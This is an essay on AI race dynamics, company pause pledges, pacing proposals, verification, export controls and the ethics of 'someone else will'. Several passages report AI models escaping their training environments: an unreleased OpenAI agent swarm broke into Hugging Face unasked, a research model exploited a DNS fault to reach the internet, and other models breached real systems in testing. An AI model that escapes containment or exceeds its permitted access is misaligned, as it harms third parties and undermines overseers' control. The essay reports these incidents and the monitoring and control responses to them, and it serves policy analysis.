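The April 2025 text still appears to be the latest published version. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

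Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause. Since October 2024, its policy had allowed it to lower its requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic will no longer necessarily halt work on a potentially dangerous model if a competitor has already released a similar one, or if Anthropic believes it has no lead over its competitors, according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, still included the appendix on competitors.

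OpenAI's clause allows it to relax its rules only after a rival has done something dangerous, while Anthropic's, as City AM describes it, can release the company from a pause just for being level with competitors.

Anthropic argued that the least careful developers would otherwise set the pace, and that a responsible developer that fell behind would lose the ability to do safety research. It also blamed politics, saying that governments had done little about AI safety since 2023 and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. In place of the old trigger, Anthropic now publishes recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for its own safety work, and risk reports with provision for outside review. Semafor quotes a board member as saying that the company did not want to tie itself "to the mast".

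A pledge to pause is meant to hold when a company is tempted to break it, which supports the critics' case. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. He also sees wider damage, asking, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" A pledge to pause is useful partly because other companies can plan around it. If the company best known for caution withdraws its pledge when competition gets intense, its rivals have less reason to believe later pledges from Anthropic or anyone else.

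Anthropic could rightly reply that withdrawing a promise openly is more honest than breaking it under pressure, but the rule was most needed in the situation that led Anthropic to drop it.

Google DeepMind also made its commitments conditional. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it said that some protections are much less valuable to society unless all relevant developers apply them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. This is looser than OpenAI's clause because it doesn't specify what conduct by a rival would count.

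### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI slowed down on its own twice in the second half of 2026. In July, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then checked the remaining work case by case.

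On 7 August OpenAI announced a second problem. It could not rule out that Astra, a different model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, meaning roughly that it could find and exploit serious weaknesses in well-defended systems without human help. The company said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

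On 18 August, OpenAI described the resulting pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold. Smaller training runs continued, as did the Astra work that already met the new security standard. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, told reporters that the affected teams would have to wait "as long as it takes", Business Today reported.

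OpenAI's second pause followed another escape. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a fault in the system that translates internet names into addresses and gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company now trains frontier models without a live internet connection and has built a control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

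OpenAI did not wait for its competitors in either case. In August Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, although Anthropic had also found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during testing. The September pause began about a week after David Sacks argued that any company worried about its models could slow down on its own. OpenAI's conduct supports his argument, but only for pauses of a week or two.

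OpenAI did not publish an estimate of the sales or research time it lost to the pauses, though it wrote in August of "great cost and delays" to its research and in November of "a real competitive cost". The only figure it gave was for the new monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. OpenAI also said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements slow down releases, and that it had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards.

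The two pauses together lasted about 25 days. By the shortest estimate, the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind American ones in early December. American companies would have lost about a quarter of that lead if they had all stopped completely for 25 days while Chinese developers kept their pace. The actual loss was probably smaller, because OpenAI stopped only part of its work and the other American companies carried on.

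Both pauses came after something had gone wrong, and a company has selfish reasons to stop when its own models break into other people's computers. They are weaker evidence of what a company would do if the danger were only a forecast, or if most of the harm would fall on others. Anthropic's six-week delay of its latest frontier model in November is a little closer to that case. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to build stronger protections against hacking, and that Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

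## What can be done about a rival other than matching it?

A government worried about a rival's AI can use some of its lead time for safety work, make an agreement with the rival, or try to hold the rival back. Only an agreement needs the rival's consent, but it could provide far more time than any lead. The government can also combine these approaches, for instance by restricting chip exports to lengthen its lead and using the extra months for safety work.

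### Slowing down within one's lead

The best-known proposal for using a lead this way is the one Amodei made in September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Part of his reason was the July break-in at Hugging Face, which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out without being asked to. He worried that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His plan has three steps:

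1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access an employee has. They check the company's training methods as well as its finished models, and report incidents.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects some of this to need government support, because competitors who coordinate can run into legal trouble.
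3. *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify them.

Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, not to stop training models altogether. He also wants outsiders to confirm that they have done so. Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right".

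Amodei would limit any slowdown to the length of the American lead. He argues that Chinese projects that pulled ahead would risk losing control of their systems or, if they kept control, could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*).

On this view, a country that uses four months of a seven-month lead for testing has three left, unless it can regain some. But this holds only if the rival keeps its speed when the leader slows down, and there are good reasons to think that China wouldn't.

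### How much of the lead would a slowdown cost?

The newsletter ChinaTalk tried to answer this in December 2026. It started from an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American AI companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how AI capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage should give America a lead of about 13 months. The measured lead is about half that, and the Institute thinks distillation accounts for the missing 6.5 months or so.

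ChinaTalk suspects that China gains even more than this from following. It prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider behind the leader meets less wind. A company a few months behind can copy efficiency improvements that others have shown to work, buy training data more cheaply once it is no longer new, and pick up ideas from blog posts, gossip and spies. If the leader slows down, the follower has less to draw on.

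Suppose first that America slows down by restricting the computing power its companies may use for developing models. Capability rises with each doubling of computing power, so companies lose less ground than one might expect by giving some up. An advantage of 16 times is four doublings, which makes each doubling worth about 3.25 months of lead. If that rule holds at other ratios, the lead would gradually settle at these lengths:

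| Computing power American companies give up | Remaining advantage | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.75 months | 4.9 months |
| Three-quarters | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| Seven-eighths | 2 times | 3.25 months | 1.6 months |

American companies could give up half their computing power and keep three-quarters of their lead. This fits ChinaTalk's conclusion that such restrictions would reduce the lead substantially but probably not eliminate it.

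These numbers are uncertain, though. If drafting recovers a fixed 6.5 months instead of half the lead, giving up three-quarters of the computing power would eliminate the lead. The starting ratio is also uncertain. Parrack's estimate that America as a whole has nine times China's computing power would give about ten months by the same rule. The rule comes from a time when people did nearly all the research. Once AI systems do much of it, computing power will supply research labor as well as training runs, so giving it up may shorten the lead by more.

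The other kind of slowdown that ChinaTalk considers is a delay in releases. Companies keep building at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it. A six-month delay would probably shorten their lead by less than six months.

Suppose Chinese models are 6.5 months behind American ones, and American companies start holding every model for an extra six months before release. If Chinese progress depended entirely on learning from released American models, Chinese developers would fall to 12.5 months behind the models inside American companies. If it didn't depend on them at all, they would stay 6.5 months behind. The true gap doesn't shrink in either case, but in the second, customers would see Chinese products only about two weeks behind the American models on sale.

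American companies would lose revenue this way, although according to ChinaTalk the money wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese competitors. A government that judged the race by public rankings might also panic because the gap appeared to have closed when it hadn't.

Delaying a model's release works well against misuse by criminals, but it doesn't keep the developer from losing control of the model. OpenAI's models broke out during development, before anyone could buy them. A delay doesn't prevent theft of unreleased models either. ChinaTalk doesn't count release delays as pacing.

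The AI Futures Project estimates in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American companies stopped altogether, China would take about a year to catch up, although it puts the raw lead at only four to eight months. ChinaTalk gives a similar figure, but both groups reason from China's dependence on American work, so their agreement isn't strong confirmation. The AI Futures Project adds that pacing could lengthen the lead in the long run. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined state, so if one races to a much more capable model, China may get it too. A company that improved its security first would keep some of its lead.

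Companies can also make their models harder to copy without slowing down. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, which is especially useful for training a copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests a drop of 90 to 99% in the data distillers harvest. OpenAI says its testers now recover hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. But ChinaTalk notes that a model's actions stay visible when it edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer. A rival can train on those actions and check the results by running the code. Chinese distillers have concentrated on this kind of work. MiniMax, which accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million Chinese exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February, mainly sought coding by AI agents. Hiding reasoning gives the least protection in coding, where a lead is most valuable because coding is the skill that matters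 most for automating AI research.

### Five principles for a law

Anthropic can't slow its competitors down by example alone, and in November Amodei published an outline for legislation. It has five principles:

- *Risk assessments.* Companies assess the risks of each new frontier model when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
- *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models. The government can block a release, and can also block training or internal use.
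- *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier company has to admit them.
- *A speed limit on self-improvement.* A company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models until a waiting period has passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.
- *Pacing the frontier.* Amodei favours blocking models that cross certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

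The waiting period is the most precise of these, and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project has estimated its effect. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) assumes that the period applies to every model improvement starting in January 2027. His median forecast is that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. If Anthropic kept it up throughout, Lifland expects it would delay the two milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

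By contrast, he finds that delaying a pretraining run (the long first stage of training) by six weeks, as Anthropic has done, holds back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continues. He thinks his model slightly underestimates this effect. A delay can therefore look like a large sacrifice but achieve little, so it is important to check what work a company has actually stopped.

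A company may sell a new model while a waiting period still prevents it from using that model for its own research. Chinese developers could then start learning from the model before its maker does. A government could prevent this by delaying the release too, at a further cost to the company.

Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time alignment needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that another year or two of research would help greatly. A year is about as long as a purely American slowdown could last. Lifland thinks getting the risks that low would take many years, so only an international agreement could provide enough time. He would stop AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, he would have America resume, as slowly as it could without losing.

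In the AI Futures Project's worked example, from which Gan took the 75% chance of catastrophe, careful American pacing cuts that chance to about 40% without letting China take the lead. That is a large improvement, but the remaining risk is still horrifying. For anyone who finds these figures plausible, pacing within the lead is a way to gain time for negotiation. Someone who thinks, like Amodei, that alignment is mostly a matter of careful work can regard pacing as nearly sufficient.

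### Refusal in Washington and the charge of self-interest

The United States could slow its AI development without Beijing's consent, but any rule that binds all American companies needs support in Washington. Trump rejected the September proposal. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he has since said he is open to "reasonable" regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Bessent gave a more substantial reason, arguing that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that America's best defence is for its companies to stay at the frontier.

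Bessent's point is a good argument against a long halt in training, since defenders need strong models to find weaknesses before attackers do. It is a much weaker argument against delaying a release, because a company can give a model to the people who protect power grids and banks while withholding it from everyone else.

Others distrust the proposal because of who made it. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei was very concerned about the dangers but not enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. The technology writer Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that some people read the essay as marketing and that two American companies now dominate the frontier. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit those two.

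The motive has no bearing on whether half of America's computing power is worth three months of lead, but it does matter for promises that outsiders can't enforce. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties, and events since then support this view. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises Anthropic and OpenAI for admitting evaluators but reports that the evaluators haven't received everything that "employee-like access" suggested, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. He also doubts that required risk reports would restrain a company that set out to game them. Amodei agrees that self-regulation isn't a complete solution, so he now asks for a law.

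Shultz complains instead that Amodei inflames relations with China, the country whose cooperation America most needs. He says Amodei implies without evidence that people in China are unconcerned about alignment. This criticism seems fair, given what Chinese leaders have said publicly about losing control of AI. An American slowdown is also less likely to persuade China to slow down if it is presented as a way of staying ahead.

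### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six company heads signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The company heads were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes four layers. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an independent outside auditor, and has an independent board committee make sure problems get fixed.

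The accord includes a promise to stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, as several companies' models had done that year. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies will also meet regularly to set standards.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord doesn't limit the speed of development, so it isn't a form of pacing.

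Auditing under the commitments could reduce the pressure to match careless competitors, because companies such as OpenAI could learn from auditors' reports what standards their rivals follow. But each company may choose its own auditor and tests, so one company's clean report may mean something different from another's. A common auditor would be a small change with a large effect, and the text leaves room for one by suggesting that the commitments may be worth turning into law.

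### Talks with China

The American and Chinese governments began talking about AI under Joe Biden and discussed it again at two summits in the autumn of 2026. After Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a regular Super Intelligence Dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

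An incident channel between the US and China could prevent a serious misunderstanding without restricting either side. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted without orders. If similar agents got into Chinese government networks, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether America had attacked them. A call from Washington to explain might not convince them, but it would be better than no call.

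Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, in which Xi called on both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both sides wanted moderate regulation for safety. He also opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

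Bessent separated the agreement from the competition, saying that America must stay ahead but that a rule about humans in military operations had nothing to do with that. This distinction lets two countries keep competing over capability while they restrain particular uses. But the agreement was an oral understanding, and neither side has explained what counts as a major action. Hegseth had also announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones, and two Senate bills that would protect human judgment in warfare have not passed.

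### What verification would need

Agreements become harder as they become more ambitious. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks an agreement with China must either have strong verification or be narrow enough that cheating wouldn't give either side an overwhelming military advantage. His list of possible agreements begins with bans on particular dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, and continues with tests for acute risks, a global standards body, and perhaps a limit on the speed at which AI improves itself. He regards a broad limit on the rate of AI development as much harder, because the incentive to cheat could be enormous.

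Rival governments can reach some agreements before they trust each other. A ban on helping terrorists make pathogens would be difficult to check, but that hardly matters because neither government would have to give up anything it wants. Limits on training would need inspectors because both governments would be giving up something they want.

According to the AI Futures Project, auditors with an employee's access could probably verify how a company in their own country divides its computing power between customers, safety research and new models. Whistleblowers can expose a company that lies, and the law can punish it. Software that proves what a chip has been doing would also help, because a company is unlikely to tamper physically with its own data centres.

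Verification between states would need hardware, because a government might well tamper with other kinds of checks. The hardware could be taps that monitor the traffic on a data centre's network, or modifications that let chips run existing models but not train new ones. Inspectors would also have to find "dark compute", chips that neither side has declared. The two governments would have to agree on the auditors too, which is much harder than having one government appoint them.

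Little of this equipment is ready. Without it, the AI Futures Project thinks, a sudden agreement might require each country to switch off the large majority of its AI chips, because nobody could prove what the chips were doing. This is a strong argument for developing verification tools now, whatever one thinks about slowing down. A government that never wants a treaty would lose only the money spent on the tools, and one that changes its mind in an emergency would have an alternative to switching off most of its chips.

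A long agreement to pause development can be dangerous if chips keep piling up, because both countries can then move extremely fast as soon as it fails. The AI Futures Project calls the idle chips "dry tinder". The stockpile would also make each side more nervous about being the last to notice that the agreement had ended.

### Restricting chips

A country can impose export controls without its rival's consent, though it needs help from other countries. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies lead in computing power because of their own innovation and American export controls, and that they mainly need to avoid squandering this lead. Amodei wants America and its allies to withhold chips and chip-making machines, stop smuggling, and block remote access to data centres. Kumari reports that Amodei thinks such measures could widen the lead over the next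 three to five years.

If each doubling of computing power is worth 3.25 months, halving China's computing power relative to America's would lengthen America's lead by about three months, or perhaps half that after drafting. Selling China enough chips to double its computing power would shorten the lead by the same amount. These effects are modest for a single policy, but they matter when the whole lead is about half a year. A longer lead also gives American companies more room to slow down, so export controls and pacing support each other.

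Enforcement of American chip export controls is patchy. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that the Trump administration was open to H200 sales to China and had avoided tougher action against smuggling through Southeast Asia. Chinese companies can also rent the best American chips in data centres there, and many of the region's governments resent last year's American tariffs.

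China can also retaliate. It supplies rare earths for missiles and drones, and many of the components in American data centres. Under a truce reached in 2025, China keeps supplying rare earths in return for lower tariffs, so a harsh new export control could lead it to withhold materials that American AI companies need. Even so, Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that America would restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

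The more serious objection is that controls may produce the race they are meant to win. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent. Most of the world's advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, so an attack there would hurt both countries' AI industries.

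How China interprets the controls depends partly on what America does with the time they provide. A country that uses a wider lead for safety work threatens its rival less than one that uses it to speed up. But the rival can't easily tell the difference, and Washington's talk of "dominance" encourages the worst interpretation. Outside evaluators and an incident channel would make it easier to believe an American claim to be pacing its AI development. In this respect, controls work better alongside negotiations than as a substitute for them.

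### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes deterring rivals instead of matching them. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and could go as far as bombing data centres. A state that expected this would have little reason to make the attempt.

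A state that can stop a rival's AI project doesn't need to match it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang opposed an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they thought it would invite sabotage and escalation. They thought the great powers were already more or less able to stop one another's projects, and suggested ways to make this situation more stable, such as making clear in advance which steps would lead to which response, and building data centres far from cities.

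Nuclear deterrence depends on each side knowing roughly what would trigger an attack. An AI project has no equivalent of a missile launch, because capability rises gradually, companies run many experiments at once, and a training run for a dangerous system may look much like one for a commercial system. A state with a low threshold for attacking a rival's AI projects would be attacking ordinary businesses, while a high threshold might lead it to act too late, particularly if progress became very fast. The state would also need good intelligence about the rival's most secret work.

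Even a successful attack may delay a rival only briefly. A cyberattack that ruins a training run sets the victim back weeks or months, and destroying a data centre doesn't destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere. The victim then has strong reasons to bury its data centres, hide its research and work faster. If the victim has nuclear weapons, it may also retaliate in ways unrelated to AI.

The threat of attack is therefore more useful as a reason for restraint than as a plan. A government that knows its rivals might panic has reason to avoid secret crash programmes and to let others see enough of its work to reassure them. But if it hardens its data centres, the threat weakens and its rivals have to choose between attacking early and racing.

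The AI Futures Project proposes a version of this threat that both sides would accept in advance. As part of an international slowdown, each would be able to destroy the other's stockpiled computing power, so neither could gain by breaking the agreement and racing ahead with idle chips. This would make the threat more predictable, but it would require a treaty and inspections, so neither country could adopt it alone.

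## Does "if we don't, someone else will" excuse the choice?

In September 2014 Hong Kong police fired tear gas at peaceful pro-democracy protesters. A British company had supplied the gas with its government's approval. Philip Hammond, then foreign secretary, called this "a rather immaterial point", because the police "could buy CS gas from the US". The political theorist James Christensen calls this defence the "inconsequence argument" in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*. It is also called the no-difference argument, the claim that an act is not wrong because its bad result would happen anyway. People give the same defence for AI. A company that can't bring about a treaty or slow its rivals may decide that its own restraint would achieve nothing, so it does no wrong by building a dangerous system.

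The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this argument in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". Glover judged acts by their consequences. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on the paper, he accepted that an act isn't wrong if it truly makes no difference. But he thought people often wrongly believe that their acts make no difference.

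### Two claims in one excuse

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) retells a 1973 story by the philosopher Bernard Williams about a chemist called George. George opposes chemical weapons, but a factory that makes them offers him a job. If he turns it down, the job will go to someone who would work with far greater zeal and produce many more weapons.

People who defend taking such a job often conflate the claim that somebody will make the weapons anyway with the claim that somebody worse would make them in George's place. If George's replacement would do exactly the same work, George helps nobody by either refusing or accepting, so his reason for taking the job would have to be something else, such as the salary. If the replacement would make more weapons, George has a moral reason to accept, but then he can't also say that it makes no difference who does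 the job.

In another of Williams's stories, a traveller called Jim comes across a soldier about to shoot twenty villagers. The soldier offers to spare the other nineteen if Jim shoots one. Even many philosophers who don't judge acts only by their results think Jim may do it, and Williams supposed that it was probably right. In Victor Tadros's later version, the soldier means to kill only one villager and offers Jim some jellybeans to do it for him. The villager is no worse off if Jim agrees, but Tadros thinks agreeing is surely wrong.

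Christensen points out that Jim has to kill the villager to get his jellybeans, whereas most arms exporters would make the same profit if rebels destroyed the weapons soon after delivery. AI developers are like the exporters, since they would much prefer that nobody came to harm, and this makes their conduct less bad than Jim's. But a company that only does what its rival would have done, and does so for the revenue, is still more like the man who kills for jellybeans than the man who saved nineteen lives.

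According to NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans*, AI companies tend to reason that if they slow down, someone else will get there anyway, so it is better to arrive first as the "responsible one". A company could be right that its rivals will continue but wrong that it is more responsible than they are. Every company in the race can believe that it is the most responsible, but at most one of them is right. Amodei's "Race to the Top" also depends on a company actually being more careful than its competitors, since otherwise they have nothing to copy.

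### One bean from every bowl

Some people excuse themselves by saying that their own share of the harm is too small to matter. Glover answered with a story in which a hundred villagers sit down to lunch, each with a hundred beans in a bowl. A hundred armed bandits arrive and each steals one bowl, clearly depriving one person of lunch. On another day, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers again lose all 10,000 beans, but now each bandit can say that nobody would notice the one bean he took from them.

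Glover thought the bandits couldn't make the theft harmless by reorganising it. He proposed a "Principle of Divisibility", under which each person who contributes to a measurable harm is responsible for a fraction of it, even if nobody could notice the effect of that person's act alone. The 100 bandits took 10,000 beans in total, so each is responsible for taking a hundred beans, or one lunch.

Glover's principle applies to harms that build up gradually, such as pollution. He treated elections differently, because once a candidate has enough votes to win, further votes change nothing. AI development resembles both. Thousands of people each add a little to the speed of research, much as drivers add to pollution. But a company that releases the first model to let the public do something dangerous is more like the voter who decides an election, and the tenth company to release such a model adds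 much less danger.

Glover also described a "size illusion". Someone who sees that a gift to famine relief will not end the famine may wrongly conclude that it makes no significant difference to anyone. An engineer who says that she can't stop the AI race is probably right, but she might still delay it or make one system safer.

Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, offers a stricter proof that small contributions count. A thousand people each decide whether to raise a hand. A "discomfort machine" is attached to a victim, and its power level equals the number of raised hands. Level 0 is painless and level 1,000 is horrible, but the victim can't tell any level from the next one up. Each person might therefore think it permissible to raise a hand. Elga finds that this conclusion rests on two assumptions:

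- *No Threshold.* No level is worse for the victim than the level just below it.
- *Permissible.* If only one person's well-being is at stake, and an act leaves that person no worse off whatever else happens, the act is permissible.

Elga uses two lotteries to show that these assumptions can't both be true. Suppose lottery A picks a level from 0 to 999 at random, and lottery B adds one to whatever A picks, giving a level from 1 to 1,000. If no level is worse than the one below it, then on every draw the victim is no worse off with B than with A. It would then be permissible to choose B for the victim, which requires that B not be the worse lottery. But A and B give the same chances of every level from 1 to 999. They differ only in the remaining one-in-a-thousand chance, which brings no discomfort in A and horrible discomfort in B. B is obviously worse, so at least one of the assumptions is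 false.

Elga also uses the name "the no-difference argument" for the argument he refutes, but that argument concerns effects too small to notice. His refutation doesn't cover a person who would be replaced. If somebody else raises a hand whenever you keep yours down, the machine runs at the same level either way. A bandit who stays home saves nobody's lunch if another man takes his place. An engineer at a large AI company can't excuse herself by saying that she is one of thousands, but she can argue that the company would fill her job.

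### Would the substitute do the same?

Whether a substitute would do the same thing is a difficult factual question. According to Christensen, a government can say that an arms sale made no difference only if it knows that other suppliers are offering the same products, in the same quantities, at the same time and price, and that their governments are not about to stop them. If Britain sells to Bahrain more cheaply than America would, Bahrain can spend the savings on more weapons. In 2015 Britain licensed a company to sell Hong Kong an unlimited quantity of tear gas and similar equipment, so it couldn't know how much it had allowed or that the licence made no difference.

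Christensen thinks a seller should start by presuming that a sale makes a difference, because buyers usually choose a supplier for some advantage in quality or price. He imagines an official who approves a sale without looking at the evidence. The sale turns out to make no difference, but the official still seems to have acted wrongly, because she didn't check when innocent people's safety was at stake.

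MacAskill imagines a charity worker who saves ten lives a week and whose replacement would have saved nine, so she makes a difference of one life a week. The same subtraction works for harmful jobs. A gifted engineer on a dangerous project does less harm than her output suggests if the next applicant is nearly as good. She still does some, and the company presumably hired her because it expected her to get more done than the other applicants.

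How easily an AI company can replace a researcher who refuses a job there depends on how it hires. If it has ten posts and hundreds of qualified applicants, her refusal will have little effect. If it hires every excellent researcher it can find, her refusal leaves it with one fewer. Her replacement may also have to leave another job, perhaps at a competing AI company, which then has a vacancy.

Declining to build a system can make a difference even if a rival would build the same one six months later. Whether it does depends on what people would do with those six months. If Amodei is right about how much safety researchers could achieve with a little more time, the delay could prevent a catastrophe even though somebody would still build the system.

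### How others respond

People who argue that "someone else will" also assume that everyone else's behaviour is fixed. Glover called cases where it isn't "spirals". A political party that loses votes looks like a lost cause and then loses more, so voting for a candidate who is sure to lose can still do some good. Restraint in AI might spread in a similar way, as it did to some extent in Gan's model of three companies and among the people who raced for a £2 prize.

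Others can also respond to one party's restraint by doing more. In climate policy this is called carbon leakage. If one country burns less oil, the world price falls and other countries burn more, and factories may move to places with weaker rules. Politicians use leakage as a reason not to cut emissions. But if a country cuts 100 tonnes and others add 20, total emissions still fall by 80 tonnes. The cut is useless only if leakage is complete, and most estimates put it far below that.

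Matthew Rendall argued in *Carbon Leakage and the Argument from No Difference* (2015) that rich countries couldn't carry on as usual even if this excuse were sound. If their emissions left the victims of climate change no worse off than they would otherwise have been, those countries would still be benefiting at the victims' expense and would owe them something for it. By the same reasoning, a company could owe a good part of its earnings to the people it endangers even if its rivals would create the same danger. It could meet that debt by paying for safety research, for example, or for defences against misuse.

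An American slowdown in AI may slow Chinese developers, because they would have less to copy. If so, the excuse is weaker for a leader in AI than for a country deciding whether to burn oil, since burning less can lead other countries to burn more.

### Harms that a substitute doesn't cancel

In *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, Christensen raises another objection, which he thinks holds even when a different seller would supply the same weapons at the same price. Selling arms to a brutal government can lead its victims to believe that the seller doesn't care what happens to them. He calls the distress this causes an "expressed harm". It depends on how victims reasonably interpret the sale, so a seller can cause it without meaning any insult. Christensen compares this to an employer who rejects a black applicant because someone else is better qualified, but behaves in a way that makes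 racism the reasonable explanation.

If Britain sells a shipment of tear gas, America doesn't sell that shipment, so one country's sale replaces the other's. But several countries can offer to sell at the same time, and each offer, or invitation to an arms fair, is one more insult to the victims. A government therefore can't say that its offer changed nothing.

A seller could avoid insulting anyone by trading in secret, but Christensen replies that the public needs openness for other reasons, such as preventing corruption. He suggests that a seller might show good faith by giving the victims a large share of the profits. Britain, for example, could have donated its proceeds from the tear gas to Hong Kong's democracy movement.

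Christensen admits that expressed harm is not decisive by itself. It is surely a small harm compared with being shot, and a government that expected to prevent a massacre by selling weapons could reasonably ignore it. But it does show that Hammond was wrong to treat the source of the gas as irrelevant. An AI company that sells surveillance tools to a police state is in much the same position as the arms seller. The point is harder to apply to the general race, where nobody singles out a victim. Still, people who never agreed to the risk could well feel insulted when a company tells them that someone else would have imposed it.

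Other objections don't depend on results. Christensen sketches one about profit. A funeral director profits from death by helping the bereaved, whereas someone who arms a tyrant because a competitor would have done so profits by helping the tyrant, and treats the victims' bad luck as a business opportunity.

People who knowingly take part in a wrong can be complicit in it, and so share the blame, even if it would have gone ahead without them. A getaway driver is still guilty even if the gang had another driver waiting.

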